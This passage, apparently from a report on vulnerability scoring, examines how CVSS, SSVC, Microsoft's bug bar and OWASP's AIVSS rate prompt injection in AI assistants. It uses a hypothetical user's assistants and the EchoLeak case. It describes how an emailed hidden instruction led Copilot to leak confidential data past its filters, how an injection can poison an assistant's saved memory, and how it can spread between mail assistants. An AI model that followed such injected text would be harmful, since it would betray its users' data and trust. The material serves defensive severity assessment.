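Some assistants save notes about a user and read them again in later conversations. Suppose the caterer's document makes Maria's assistant save a note to recommend him whenever she asks about food. Even if she deletes the document, the note will keep affecting the answers she gets until someone finds and removes it.

This strengthens the case for a loss of integrity, because the attacker has now modified stored data, but it may not change the score. If the analyst considers the modification limited, Integrity is Low and the chatbot scores 4.3, whether the note distorts one answer or a year's worth of answers. An analyst could choose High because the attacker controls every later answer on the subject, but the definition covers the extent and consequences of a modification, without mentioning how long it lasts. Availability is the only impact metric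 whose definition refers to persistence. If the saved note instead makes a mail assistant forward every new invoice, Confidentiality is High, as it was for a single theft, and the score is still 6.5.

Other severity schemes do consider how long harm lasts. Microsoft's *Security bug bar sample*, an example of criteria for rating flaws, lists permanent or persistent modification of user data, including changes that remain after the software restarts.

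An injected instruction can also spread from one assistant to another. If the caterer's text tells Maria's mail assistant to include the same text in every message it sends, her colleagues' assistants may read it and do the same. Their mailboxes are separate systems, so an analyst can record the harm to them by setting Scope to Changed in version 3.1 or by rating the impact on subsequent systems in version 4.0. But the impact ratings stop at High, so in version 3.1 the leak scores 7.4 whether it affects one colleague's mailbox or ten thousand.

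FIRST mentions worms only in the optional metrics for how far exploit code has developed, where a worm is a way to deliver an attack. CVSS does not consider the number of affected customers. These limits are defensible for a system that measures a flaw's severity on one target, since a worm can also spread through an ordinary flaw, but they are less satisfactory when the flaw itself makes the assistant pass the attack on. The security vendor PointGuard AI gives propagation between models, agents and other connected software 20% of the total in its *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, but its choice is little evidence that the weight is right.

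An attacker who planted instructions in Context7 once could reach any agent that later requested the affected documentation, without contacting each programmer. CVSS 4.0 has optional fields for how a system recovers (Recovery) and whether attackers can automate the attack (Automatable). Neither affects the score, and VulnCheck left both undefined.

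## How far scores differ: the EchoLeak case and scoring studies

In June 2025 Microsoft scored EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, at 9.3. NVD analysts scored it at 7.5. The gap could come from open questions about prompt injection, like those about Maria's assistant, or from CVSS itself, since scorers also disagree about ordinary software flaws.

### What EchoLeak was

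Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the email and files that the employee can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Security found in January 2025 that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending the employee a single email. The email contained instructions to Copilot, worded like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the email along with the company's documents. The model then followed the instructions and put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker, without the employee having to click anything.

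The email had to get past Microsoft's injection classifier, and the answer had to get past its controls on outside links and images. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the record, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Customers had nothing to install, so the score couldn't help them decide what to repair first. But Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use, which makes it a good test of how CVSS handles such flaws.

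### Two official scores

GCVE (2025) reproduces both vectors. Each begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, and the remaining answers are:

- Microsoft: S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N, for a score of 9.3 (Critical)
- NVD: S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N, for a score of 7.5 (High)

The two scorers agree on six metrics and disagree on Scope and Integrity. Both get an exploitability subscore of 3.887, so the whole gap between their scores comes from the rest of the formula.

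- Microsoft: ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.6568, and Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717. The score is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3.
- NVD: ISS = 0.56, and Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The score is 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

If Microsoft had changed only Scope to match the NVD, its score would have fallen to 8.2. Changing only Integrity would have lowered it to 8.6, so Scope has the larger effect.

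The NVD gives its reasons in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025), a table that compares its answers with Microsoft's for 40 flaws. On Scope, the NVD analysts wrote: "Unclear if Scope change occurs. No identification of security boundaries being crossed." On Integrity, they wrote "No integrity impacts identified".

These are stock phrases, and the same comment on Scope appears beside 12 of the 40 flaws. Microsoft rated Scope as Changed for 13 of the 40, and the NVD agreed only once. Microsoft publicly described EchoLeak in one sentence, as AI command injection in Copilot that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. That sentence doesn't mention a boundary or an altered answer, so the NVD's score of 7.5 probably reflects how little Microsoft disclosed more than a considered view of how Copilot works.

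A description with little detail can also raise a score. For another flaw in the table, CVE-2025-21355, Microsoft rated Integrity and Availability as None, and the NVD changed both to High because it found no "limiting factors" listed.

The fuller account of EchoLeak supports the NVD on Scope and Microsoft on Integrity. Aim Security called the flaw an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that an outsider's text caused the model to retrieve the company's private data. Despite the name, the evidence favours the NVD's value of Unchanged for Scope, as with Maria's mailbox, because Copilot already had permission to read whatever the employee could open. It favours Microsoft's rating of Low for Integrity because the attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer and could tell it not to mention the email. Combining Unchanged Scope with Low Integrity gives 8.2, a score that neither organisation published.

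The official score a customer sees depends on where they look. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows 9.3, while *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from the security company Aqua Security's database shows 7.5. Three days after publication, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025), on a tracking site, listed only Microsoft's vector. Under the rules NIST adopted in April 2026, the second score might never have appeared, because Microsoft had already supplied one.

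### How the score changes with other answers

Microsoft and the NVD agreed that EchoLeak needs no user interaction and has low attack complexity, but both ratings are open to dispute. The table shows scores for combinations of the alternative ratings. Only the two scores marked "published" are official, and the other fourteen are calculations with the CVSS version 3.1 formula. Confidentiality impact is High for every score.

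| | Scope Changed, Integrity Low | Scope Changed, Integrity None | Scope Unchanged, Integrity Low | Scope Unchanged, Integrity None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction, low complexity | 9.3 (published by Microsoft) | 8.6 | 8.2 | 7.5 (published by the NVD) |
| Interaction required, low complexity | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| No interaction, high complexity | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Interaction required, high complexity | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

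The case for scoring User Interaction as Required is that the employee has to ask Copilot something before it reads the email, just as Maria has to ask about her dentist. Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" and say it needs no user interaction, but their own account includes this later question. An attack can be zero-click and still need a question, but Required is the more literal answer under version 3.1.

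A High complexity rating is easier to justify under version 4.0's definition than under version 3.1's. The attacker had to defeat several defences, but once he had found an email that worked, he could probably send it to other companies that used Copilot.

Setting these two metrics to Required and Low, with Scope Unchanged and Integrity Low, gives a score of 7.1, which is 2.2 points below Microsoft's. Another careful analyst could choose a different cell. The sixteen cells range from 5.3 to 9.3, with one score rated Critical, seven High and eight Medium.

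The agreement between Microsoft and the NVD on user interaction is also weaker evidence than it looks. For six other flaws in the comparison table, NVD analysts changed Microsoft's rating from Required to None with the comment "User Interaction not identified". They apparently choose None when the public information doesn't mention a user action. Microsoft's sentence about EchoLeak doesn't mention one, so they would probably have chosen None even if the employee had to ask a question.

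### Why prompt injection has no single score

Companies that test software sometimes need a starting score before they know much about a flaw. *Prompt injection*, an entry in the testing firm Fluid Attacks' catalogue, gives a default score of 4.3 under CVSS 3.1. Its vector differs from the NVD's vector for EchoLeak in three metrics: the attacker needs an ordinary account (PR:L), reads nothing confidential (C:N) and can distort the application's output to a limited extent (I:L).

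Microsoft's score for EchoLeak is five points higher than Fluid Attacks' default score for prompt injection because the EchoLeak attacker needed no account and could read confidential files, and because Microsoft judged that the harm crossed a security boundary. The two scores don't contradict each other, since Fluid Attacks calls the consequences of prompt injection "entirely contextual" and warns that its default may change with the context.

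A CVSS vector describes what an attacker can do through a particular flaw. "Prompt injection" names only the method of attack, so it has no single score. Neither does SQL injection, because one flaw may let an attacker read one table and another may let them take over the whole database server.

Averaging scores over many flaws doesn't solve the problem. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a test of add-on skills for AI agents, reports a mean CVSS 4.0 score of 3.57 for skills with prompt injection problems and 4.16 for skills with command injection problems. A score of 3.57 is Low severity, but that mean describes only the skills in the sample. A sample of office assistants with access to company files would probably score much higher.

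*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tests NeuroSploit, an automated attack program, on ordinary flaws in a practice network, and its results suggest how much accuracy is lost by scoring flaws by type. When language models scored this way, they missed the experts' scores by 0.74 points on average, and four findings were off by two severity ratings. NeuroSploit's own scores missed by 0.12 points on average, using evidence from the attack such as whether it had cracked a stolen password hash and what the account could then do. Scoring by type is unlikely to work better for prompt injection, because its impact depends heavily on what the assistant can reach.

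### Fifty-six attacks and four rating methods

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, carried out an early test of whether existing methods suit attacks on language models. They chose eight published attacks of each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and the poisoning of training data. They then rated all 56 in four ways:

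- CVSS
- DREAD, which averages five marks out of ten for qualities such as damage and reproducibility
- the OWASP Risk Rating, which combines marks for likelihood and impact
- SSVC, a decision tree that ends in a recommendation such as "Immediate" or "Defer"

Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) supplied the ratings. The researchers averaged the answers, reviewed the models' reasoning and found little variation between attacks. They concluded that existing methods are inadequate, especially those with a fixed set of answers, like CVSS.

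Their own CVSS scores for the eight prompt injection attacks vary quite a lot, though, from 5.9 to 9.3, which covers Medium, High and Critical. The DREAD scores range only from 6.2 to 8.0, and SSVC gives "Immediate" for seven of the eight.

The claim about CVSS rests on entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread, which the researchers calculated separately for each metric. Attack Vector has an entropy close to zero because it is Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, but that answer may be correct. A collection of website flaws would also be almost entirely Network, and that wouldn't mean CVSS can't rate websites. Several metrics that each vary a little can also combine to produce very different scores, as the EchoLeak table shows.

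Much of the remaining uniformity could come from the scoring procedure. Many of the attacks are techniques from research papers that aren't tied to a particular product, so scorers have to guess the impact without knowing what the assistant can access. Similar guesses produce similar ratings. Averaging the scores from three models also removes some of the variation between them.

The models also made mistakes. Llama initially set User Interaction to Required because the attacker interacts with the system, but the metric covers only interaction by other people. When GPT-4o applied the OWASP method, it gave two attacks identical marks and changed some of them only after the researchers asked for distinct evaluations. Such a request can produce different marks even if the attacks don't differ.

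The arithmetic also contains errors. Three of the eight scores for one group of jailbreaks don't match their printed vectors. The formula gives 5.8 for two attacks listed at 7.2, and 3.7 for one listed at 5.4.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method against nine known flaws, and seven of the nine CVSS vectors matched the NVD's exactly. In one of the other two, the models' vector had None for Privileges Required where the NVD's had High, which raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. The seven matches could overstate the method's accuracy, because the flaws date from 2014 to 2019 and the models may have seen the official scores in training.

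The study is therefore weak evidence of a fault in CVSS, but it does show how little CVSS can distinguish when nobody specifies the product. Its suggestion that a rating method should account for success rates is good, but it doesn't depend on the 56 scores.

### Later tests of language models as scorers

A much larger study has since tested whether language models can assign CVSS values reliably. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 known flaws, withholding the CVE identifiers so that the models couldn't recall the published vectors. They then compared each model's accuracy with that of a rule that always picks the most common value.

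| Metric | Most common value | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 72.65% | 89.42% |
| Attack Complexity | 83.85% | 84.66% |
| Privileges Required | 49.51% | 71.61% |
| User Interaction | 63.26% | 88.95% |
| Scope | 67.84% | 76.68% |
| Confidentiality | 45.36% | 76.05% |

GPT-5 scored best on every metric in the table except Attack Vector, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best. On Attack Complexity, even GPT-5 barely improved on a rule that doesn't use the description. Attack Complexity was also the only CVSS metric that Mansour Bahar and Wazan considered suitable for telling attacks apart.

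Combining the three models' answers was meant mainly to cancel out their individual errors, but it helped only slightly because the models tended to misclassify the same flaws. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to descriptions that are ambiguous or lack context, which was also the NVD's difficulty with EchoLeak.

The accuracy figures are reliable only if the published vectors are correct, which isn't always a safe assumption. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of security tests for language models, describes a question about CVE-2025-3484 whose answer key gave AV:L/UI:R, which scores 7.8. The test marked most of the models wrong for answering AV:N/UI:N, which scores 9.8 and matches the score from the Zero Day Initiative, which published the record.

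### How much people disagree about ordinary flaws

Human scores aren't a stable standard either. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of flaw under version 3.1. They disagreed about Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, even for familiar problems such as cross-site scripting. When 59 of the users scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed at least one severity rating.

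Carelessness may explain part of this. Participants said an assessment takes about five minutes on average, and 30% had never read the CVSS documentation. But Wunder and colleagues found that errors were more closely related to the metrics themselves than to the scorers' experience or knowledge of the documentation. They also summarise an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which found that 38% of evaluations under version 2 differed in severity from the NVD's.

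Published scores show similar disagreement. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared vectors for 44,180 flaws that both the NVD and a CVE Numbering Authority had scored. For 194 of the 266 authorities (73%), the median number of differing metrics per flaw was at least one. Most disagreements were over Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the impact metrics.

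Sometimes a single authority scores similar records differently. Zhang and colleagues cite two Microsoft records that have the same description but four different vectors between them. Such differences may be valid, since two flaws can differ in ways that a brief description leaves out. After discussing such cases with the NVD, several authorities and FIRST's special interest group, the researchers concluded that some differences come from human error and others are justified. They also found that agreement has improved since 2025.

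### How much is specific to prompt injection

The disagreement over EchoLeak is unremarkable by these standards. Microsoft and the NVD agreed on 75% of its metrics, versus 82.2% across all 40 flaws in their comparison. They differed on at least one metric for 32 of the 40.

Scope, which accounts for most of the gap between EchoLeak's scores, caused more disagreements in that table than any other metric (13 out of 57). Allodi and colleagues left it out of a 2020 study of scoring accuracy because even the designers of CVSS had trouble agreeing on its value.

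The involvement of AI doesn't by itself seem to make scorers disagree more. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) covers 32 flaws scored by HiddenLayer, a company that looks for security problems in AI software, and reports 92.6% agreement. Two runs of flaws with identical vectors, 17 flaws in all, inflate that figure because the NVD agreed completely on them. Without them, agreement is 84.2%, close to Microsoft's figure. The 32 flaws are mostly conventional programming flaws in machine-learning tools, so they don't raise the questions that prompt injection does.

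The difficulties specific to prompt injection are easier to see in the metrics on which Microsoft and the NVD agreed. For many ordinary flaws, an analyst could settle User Interaction by finding out whether someone has to open a file. Reddy and Gujral provide that kind of information for EchoLeak, but it is still unclear whether asking an assistant an ordinary question should count as interaction. More detail about Microsoft's classifier might show how often it stopped similar emails, but CVSS doesn't specify how effective a filter must be before Attack Complexity becomes High.

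Even this contrast is a matter of degree, since cross-site scripting raises a similar question about ordinary use, and Wunder's participants disagreed about it too. The study also can't show how much prompt injection adds to the disagreement. The researchers deliberately focused on metrics that depend little on context, and left out Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and the three impact metrics. Complexity and impact are among the hardest metrics to score for an assistant like Maria's.

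A direct test would have the same analysts score pairs of flaws with equally detailed descriptions, such as a stored script that steals a user's email and an injected instruction that does the same. If their scores varied more for the injected instructions, the difference would measure how much prompt injection adds to the usual inconsistency in CVSS scoring.

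## Adding context: CVSS's optional metrics, severity tables and decision trees

Microsoft's and the NVD's scores for EchoLeak are both Base scores, so by design they leave out the customer's defences, the value of the customer's data and whether anyone is carrying out the attack. Most of the scores that critics of CVSS complain about are also Base scores. A defender of CVSS can reply that these critics want the Base score to cover factors that FIRST assigned to other metrics.

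### What the optional metrics add

Version 4.0 has three optional groups of metrics.

- The Threat group has one metric, Exploit Maturity (E). Its value is Attacked if someone has reported attacks or if tools exist that make them easy, Proof-of-Concept if only a demonstration is public, and Unreported if there is neither. If nobody sets it, the calculation assumes Attacked.
- The Environmental group lets a customer replace any Base answer with one that holds locally, such as Modified User Interaction in place of User Interaction. It also lets customers rate how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system matter to them.
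- The Supplemental group records further facts, such as whether attackers can automate the attack and whether it could injure someone. These never change the score.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) makes the customer responsible for the Threat and Environmental metrics and labels each score by the metrics it uses. A CVSS-BTE score, for example, uses Base, Threat and Environmental metrics.

This division of labour makes sense because no single score is right for both a mailbox full of contracts and one full of newsletters. Maria's employer knows which kind she has connected to her assistant, but the assistant's maker can't know. The CVSS SIG, FIRST's special interest group for the standard, therefore advises customers not to run their repair programmes on Base scores alone. Its worked example starts from the same vector as the home router, which scores 9.3. Putting the device behind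 a firewall lowers the score to 8.7, and adding a system that recognises and blocks the attack lowers it to 7.7.

On this view, several complaints about prompt injection scores are much weaker. The modified impact metrics cover what the assistant can reach, and Modified Attack Complexity covers a filter that the employer installs. An attack that spreads by itself can be marked with the Supplemental metric Automatable. The success rate still can't be recorded, because Modified Attack Complexity has the same two values as Attack Complexity.

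### Rescoring Maria's mail assistant

Suppose Maria's employer runs her mail assistant on its own servers and controls every setting. An attack that steals her mail after she asks for a summary has a CVSS 4.0 Base score of 7.1. The employer then makes three changes, and an analyst checks whether anyone is using the attack.

| Change | Metric | Score with this change alone | Score with all changes so far |
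|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant ignores mail from outside the company, so the attacker needs a colleague's account | Modified Privileges Required: None to Low | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Maria must approve every outgoing message | Modified User Interaction: Passive to Active | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| The assistant can search only a folder of meeting notices | Modified Vulnerable System Confidentiality: High to Low | 5.3 | 4.8 |
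| A demonstration is public, but nobody has reported attacks | Exploit Maturity: undefined to Proof-of-Concept | 5.7 | 1.9 |

The full vector is now `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N/E:P/MPR:L/MUI:A/MVC:L`. Anyone can see from it which answers came from the vendor and which from the employer.

Of the employer's three changes, narrowing the search lowers the score by far the most, which seems right. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, makes the same point about limiting an agent to one record instead of a whole database: "you've turned a breach into a log entry." The small effect of ignoring outside mail is harder to defend. That change shuts out nearly everyone on the internet but lowers the score by only 0.2 points, because the lookup table keeps the flaw at the same level for ease of access.

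The employer could instead stop the assistant from sending anything out. If data had no other way to leave, Confidentiality would become None and the vector would score 0. But a malicious document could still distort the summary, so the analyst should also set Modified Vulnerable System Integrity to Low. Without the other changes, that raises the score to 5.3, the same as the chatbot's.

The defence makes much of the final number depend on the customer's judgement. FIRST provides no list of which control justifies which change, so two employers with identical restrictions could arrive at different scores. The CVSS SIG's own example eventually lowers the flaw's score from 9.3 to 0.1, a wider range than all the disputed answers for EchoLeak produce. Even the SIG makes a mistake in this example. It justifies one step by saying that User Interaction moves from Passive to Active, but the starting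 vector has None. If the vector had started with Passive, that step would have left the score at 5.4.

### Who can fill in the metrics for a hosted assistant

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification assumes that Threat and Environmental information is available only to the end consumer. This is true of a router that the customer runs on site. But most people use assistants that run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor and the customer each have only part of the information needed for the score.

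| Information | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Which mailboxes and files the assistant can open | The customer |
| What the customer would lose if they leaked | The customer |
| Whether Maria must approve outgoing mail | The customer, if the vendor documents the setting |
| Which injection filter is running today and how often it fails | The vendor |
| Whether anyone has tried the attack | Mostly the vendor, which keeps the logs |

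The defence therefore holds for access and for the value of the data, but largely fails for the filter. The CVSS SIG recommends that customers validate a control before they count it in a score. If the control blocks known attacks, they can check that it has the right signature. A company could send test injections to its hosted assistant, but the result might not hold next week because the provider may have changed the service. Microsoft (2026), for example, updates its cloud services continuously, "often without customer action required".

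When the vendor makes every repair, as with EchoLeak, customers have no repairs to prioritize and so lose the main reason to rescore. The calculation is probably more useful before any particular flaw appears, to help them choose what to connect.

The NVD assesses only Base metrics. The CVSS SIG concedes that customers have to supply the data for Environmental metrics and that keeping it up to date takes real work. It suggests using the company's equipment register, which probably lists Maria's laptop but may well not list which folders her assistant can open.

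### Evidence that anyone is attacking

Exploit Maturity lowered the restricted assistant's score from 4.8 to 1.9, a larger drop than the employer's three changes together had made from the Base score of 7.1. The metric has a larger effect in version 4.0 than in version 3.1. In version 3.1, a public demonstration with no known attacks multiplies the score by 0.94, which would lower the mail assistant's score from 6.5 to 6.2. In version 4.0, the same evidence lowers it from 7.1 to 5.7.

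The CVSS SIG estimates that only three to five per cent of CVE records have known exploits, so a calculation that assumes an exploit exists overstates the severity of nearly all of them. That is a good reason to give the metric so much weight. But it works only if attacks become known, and the evidence of prompt injection attacks is poor.

EchoLeak shows how poorly CVSS's Exploit Maturity metric fits prompt injection. CISA recorded the flaw's exploitation status as "none", but EIP, a site that tracks published exploits, lists four. Two are copies of one author's scripts for detecting the attack, one is a written analysis, and the fourth is a general tool that tests whether chatbots leak data through links and images. An analyst could choose Unreported by relying on CISA, Proof-of-Concept because of the written analysis, or Attacked if the testing tool makes attacks easier. There is also little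 difference here between a demonstration and a usable attack, since the exploit is a paragraph of English that anyone can copy.

EIP also lists EchoLeak's score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), FIRST's statistical estimate of the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The score is 4.6%, higher than for about 90% of flaws. But Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before publishing the record, so any attempt to exploit it would fail.

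The largest attempt to compare expert opinion with recorded incidents comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Its August 2026 list for language model applications ranks prompt injection first, as earlier editions did. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have ranked outside the top ten based on recorded incidents alone.

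According to ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and 6,639 of them had enough detail for its classifiers to sort by type. A vote by practitioners then counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. OWASP gave the vote more weight because it sees the list as a consensus product and didn't think one noisy year of data should overturn the judgement of hundreds of people.

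OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, and a low count wouldn't show that the defences are unnecessary. But a small risk would also produce a low count, and we can't tell which explanation is right because the incident records don't include how many attacks the defences stopped.

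There are other possible explanations. Vendors of hosted services often fix flaws without publishing a record. A classifier might also file an incident under its consequence, so that an injected agent that deletes files counts as "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more power than it needs. The earlier explanation is also hard to reconcile with a remark by Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, who told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, we would expect to see more successful attacks.

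Even if OWASP is right, its list can't supply the missing evidence for a CVSS score, because it ranks kinds of risk, while Exploit Maturity applies to a single flaw. The defence effect is still a reason for caution with the value Unreported, especially for hosted assistants, where a customer may have heard of no attacks only because the vendor hasn't disclosed any.

### Microsoft's severity table

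Rating the outcome directly, without a formula, avoids some of these difficulties. In 2023, Microsoft added AI flaws to its "bug bar", the criteria it uses to rate reported flaws. The rating for prompt injection then depended on how far the text changed the model's behaviour and who saw the result. In the version in place in June 2026, it depends on what the attacker achieves and whether a user has to act.

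| What prompt injection allows | Severity |
|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data, or performing privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
| The same, with some user interaction, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Influencing or manipulating the output | None listed |

These are guidelines, and Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. In May 2026 the company said it was not changing its bug bar "at this time", although researchers were finding flaws faster.

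The table makes some cases quick to rate. If Maria's assistant leaks her invoices while she is asleep, the flaw is Critical, and the analyst doesn't have to draw a boundary between the mailbox and the assistant. But ordinary use is still open to dispute. When Maria asks about her dentist, she interacts with the assistant without clicking on anything the caterer sent, so an analyst could defend either rating.

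The table also distinguishes poorly between the most severe attacks. If Maria doesn't have to act, an attacker who can forward her mail and one who can run any command on her laptop are both rated Critical, although their CVSS 3.1 scores are 7.5 and 9.8. The summary that leaves out the caterer's cancellation fee gets no severity rating. Microsoft now classifies content problems only as in or out of scope for investigation. One of its content categories covers misleading text meant to manipulate "public understanding", which is a poor fit for a summary that affects one customer.

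Microsoft also states that extracting a service's hidden system instructions is not a vulnerability, while VulnCheck scored the same kind of extraction at 4.3 in the REMS monitoring product. Neither position is plainly wrong, since hidden instructions may contain nothing important or may help with a later attack. But a customer who compares the two companies' products by their published flaws will be misled.

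### SSVC and what to do about EchoLeak

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a recommended action instead of a severity score. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, developed it, and CISA uses its own version. An analyst answers a few questions in order, four in CISA's version, and each answer selects a branch of a decision tree.

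- Exploitation: is there no sign of an exploit, a public proof of concept, or active exploitation?
- Automatable: can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Technical Impact: does the attacker get partial or total control of the software, or of the information on it?
- Mission and Well-being: how badly would the attack disrupt the organisation's essential work or harm people?

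The tree ends in one of four actions. Track means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* means the same with closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and repairing it sooner than usual. Act means involving the organisation's leaders and repairing it as soon as possible.

For EchoLeak, according to EIP's copy of the record, CISA answered "none" for Exploitation, "yes" for Automatable and "total" for Technical Impact. Each organisation has to answer the remaining question itself. The table shows the outcomes for those answers, and what the outcomes would have been with more evidence of attacks.

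| Exploitation | Mission and Well-being: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CISA's answer) | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | Attend | Act | Act |

The answer for Automatable is easy to accept, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of addresses. Rating Technical Impact as total is more debatable, because the attacker could obtain whatever Copilot found for one employee, which may be a great deal, but didn't control Copilot as a whole. The choice makes no difference here, because partial leads to the same three actions in the top row.

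SSVC's main advantage for prompt injection is that it avoids the disagreement over Scope and Integrity in EchoLeak's two official scores and requires organisations to consider their own stake, which CVSS leaves to an optional metric. The drawback is that its recommendation depends mostly on Exploitation, where the evidence for prompt injection is weakest. In a company where the attack would do medium damage, a single report of real attacks changes the recommendation from Track to Act.

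Every action in the tree also sets a timetable for repairs, so the tree has the same problem with hosted services. A company told to "attend" to EchoLeak could have switched Copilot off or restricted its access, but only Microsoft could fix the flaw. SSVC has a separate tree that helps suppliers decide how urgently to produce a fix, and it suits hosted assistants better.

### Recording what the attacker gains

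An administrator may read a CVSS vector, a severity label or an SSVC recommendation and still not know what a successful attacker could do. In a commentary for SC Media, Kevin E. Greene of BeyondTrust argues that what the attacker could do should determine which flaw is repaired first. He wants every vulnerability record to state, in machine-readable fields, what authority an attacker needs beforehand, what authority the attack gives them, and what that authority lets them control. Greene has a commercial interest in this proposal because BeyondTrust sells products that control privileges.

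Greene's examples are ordinary flaws in Cisco products. The record for CVE-2026-76460 shows that the attacker needs no privileges and that Scope is Changed, but only a note about signs of compromise shows that the attacker can end up running commands as root, the most powerful account. In another case, attackers used one flaw to create an account on a device and a second, scored 7.2, to go from that account to root. Greene accepts that score but points out that it doesn't show that the flaw completes a takeover.

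Greene doesn't discuss AI agents, but his questions suit them well because much of the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

| Maria's product | Authority needed | Authority gained | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | None, only a document that she asks about | Influence over an answer | That answer |
| Mail assistant | None, only a document that she asks about | Reading and sending mail as Maria | Her mailbox, and anyone who trusts mail from her |
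| Agent with command access | None, only a document that she asks about | Running commands as Maria | Her laptop, and services whose passwords are saved on it |

The entry for the mail assistant records that the attacker can now write to Maria's colleagues in her name. The CVSS vector leaves this out, though it does record the stolen mail as a High impact on Confidentiality. The employer's assistants are supposed to ignore mail from outside, but an attacker who gets one malicious document past that rule can use Maria's assistant to send instructions to everyone else's. The rule doesn't block those instructions because they come from inside the company.

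An agent's authority is harder to record than that of a router account. The caterer can use Maria's permissions only by persuading a program that holds them, which works perhaps one time in twenty. A record that lists "reading and sending mail as Maria" would not show that success rate. And when customers decide what to connect to a product, its vendor can only enter the worst case in the field.

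Greene goes too far when he calls a flaw with a score of 10 "operationally ineffective" if it is not at a privilege boundary. A flaw that only shuts down a hospital's network gives the attacker no new authority but could still be disastrous. Similarly, when the recruiter's system approves a CV because of a hidden instruction, the candidate gets an interview without gaining access to anything.

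## The OWASP scoring system for AI agents

Greene would list an agent's powers next to the CVSS score. OWASP, the foundation behind the ranked list of risks for language model applications, includes them in the score itself. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to ten properties of the agent, such as how freely it acts and how much it remembers.

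AIVSS is still a draft. OWASP released version 0.5 for comment in 2025, and version 0.8 seems to be the latest. Ken Huang, one of the project's leaders, dates that release to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The two versions use different formulas and can score the same flaw more than four points apart, so an AIVSS score means little without its version number.

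### The case for scoring the agent

OWASP argues that an agent's abilities multiply the harm a technical flaw can do. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool. OWASP considers the same flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, and thinks the rating should rise from High to Critical in that case.

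Huang argues more broadly in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* that scoring systems designed for conventional software struggle with agents. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* adds the practical argument that security teams, which are already overloaded, can keep using a scale they know. Lakera sells AI security and its staff contributed to AIVSS, but the argument is reasonable.

CVSS 4.0 already rates harm to subsequent systems, which weakens the SQL example. OWASP tells assessors to base that rating on everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools and through other agents. An assessor who does this has counted much of the extra danger before considering any of the ten properties.

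OWASP's advice on repairs is a better reason to look at the agent separately. If the CVSS score is low and the agent's properties add a lot to it, OWASP recommends constraining the agent, for example by removing tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. It warns that patching the flaw alone will not reduce the score much. This advice suits prompt injection, which nobody can patch completely, better than it suits ordinary flaws. Replacing a compromised software library, for example, removes the flaw whatever the agent can do.

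### The ten factors

An assessor rates each property, or factor, at 0, 0.5 or 1.

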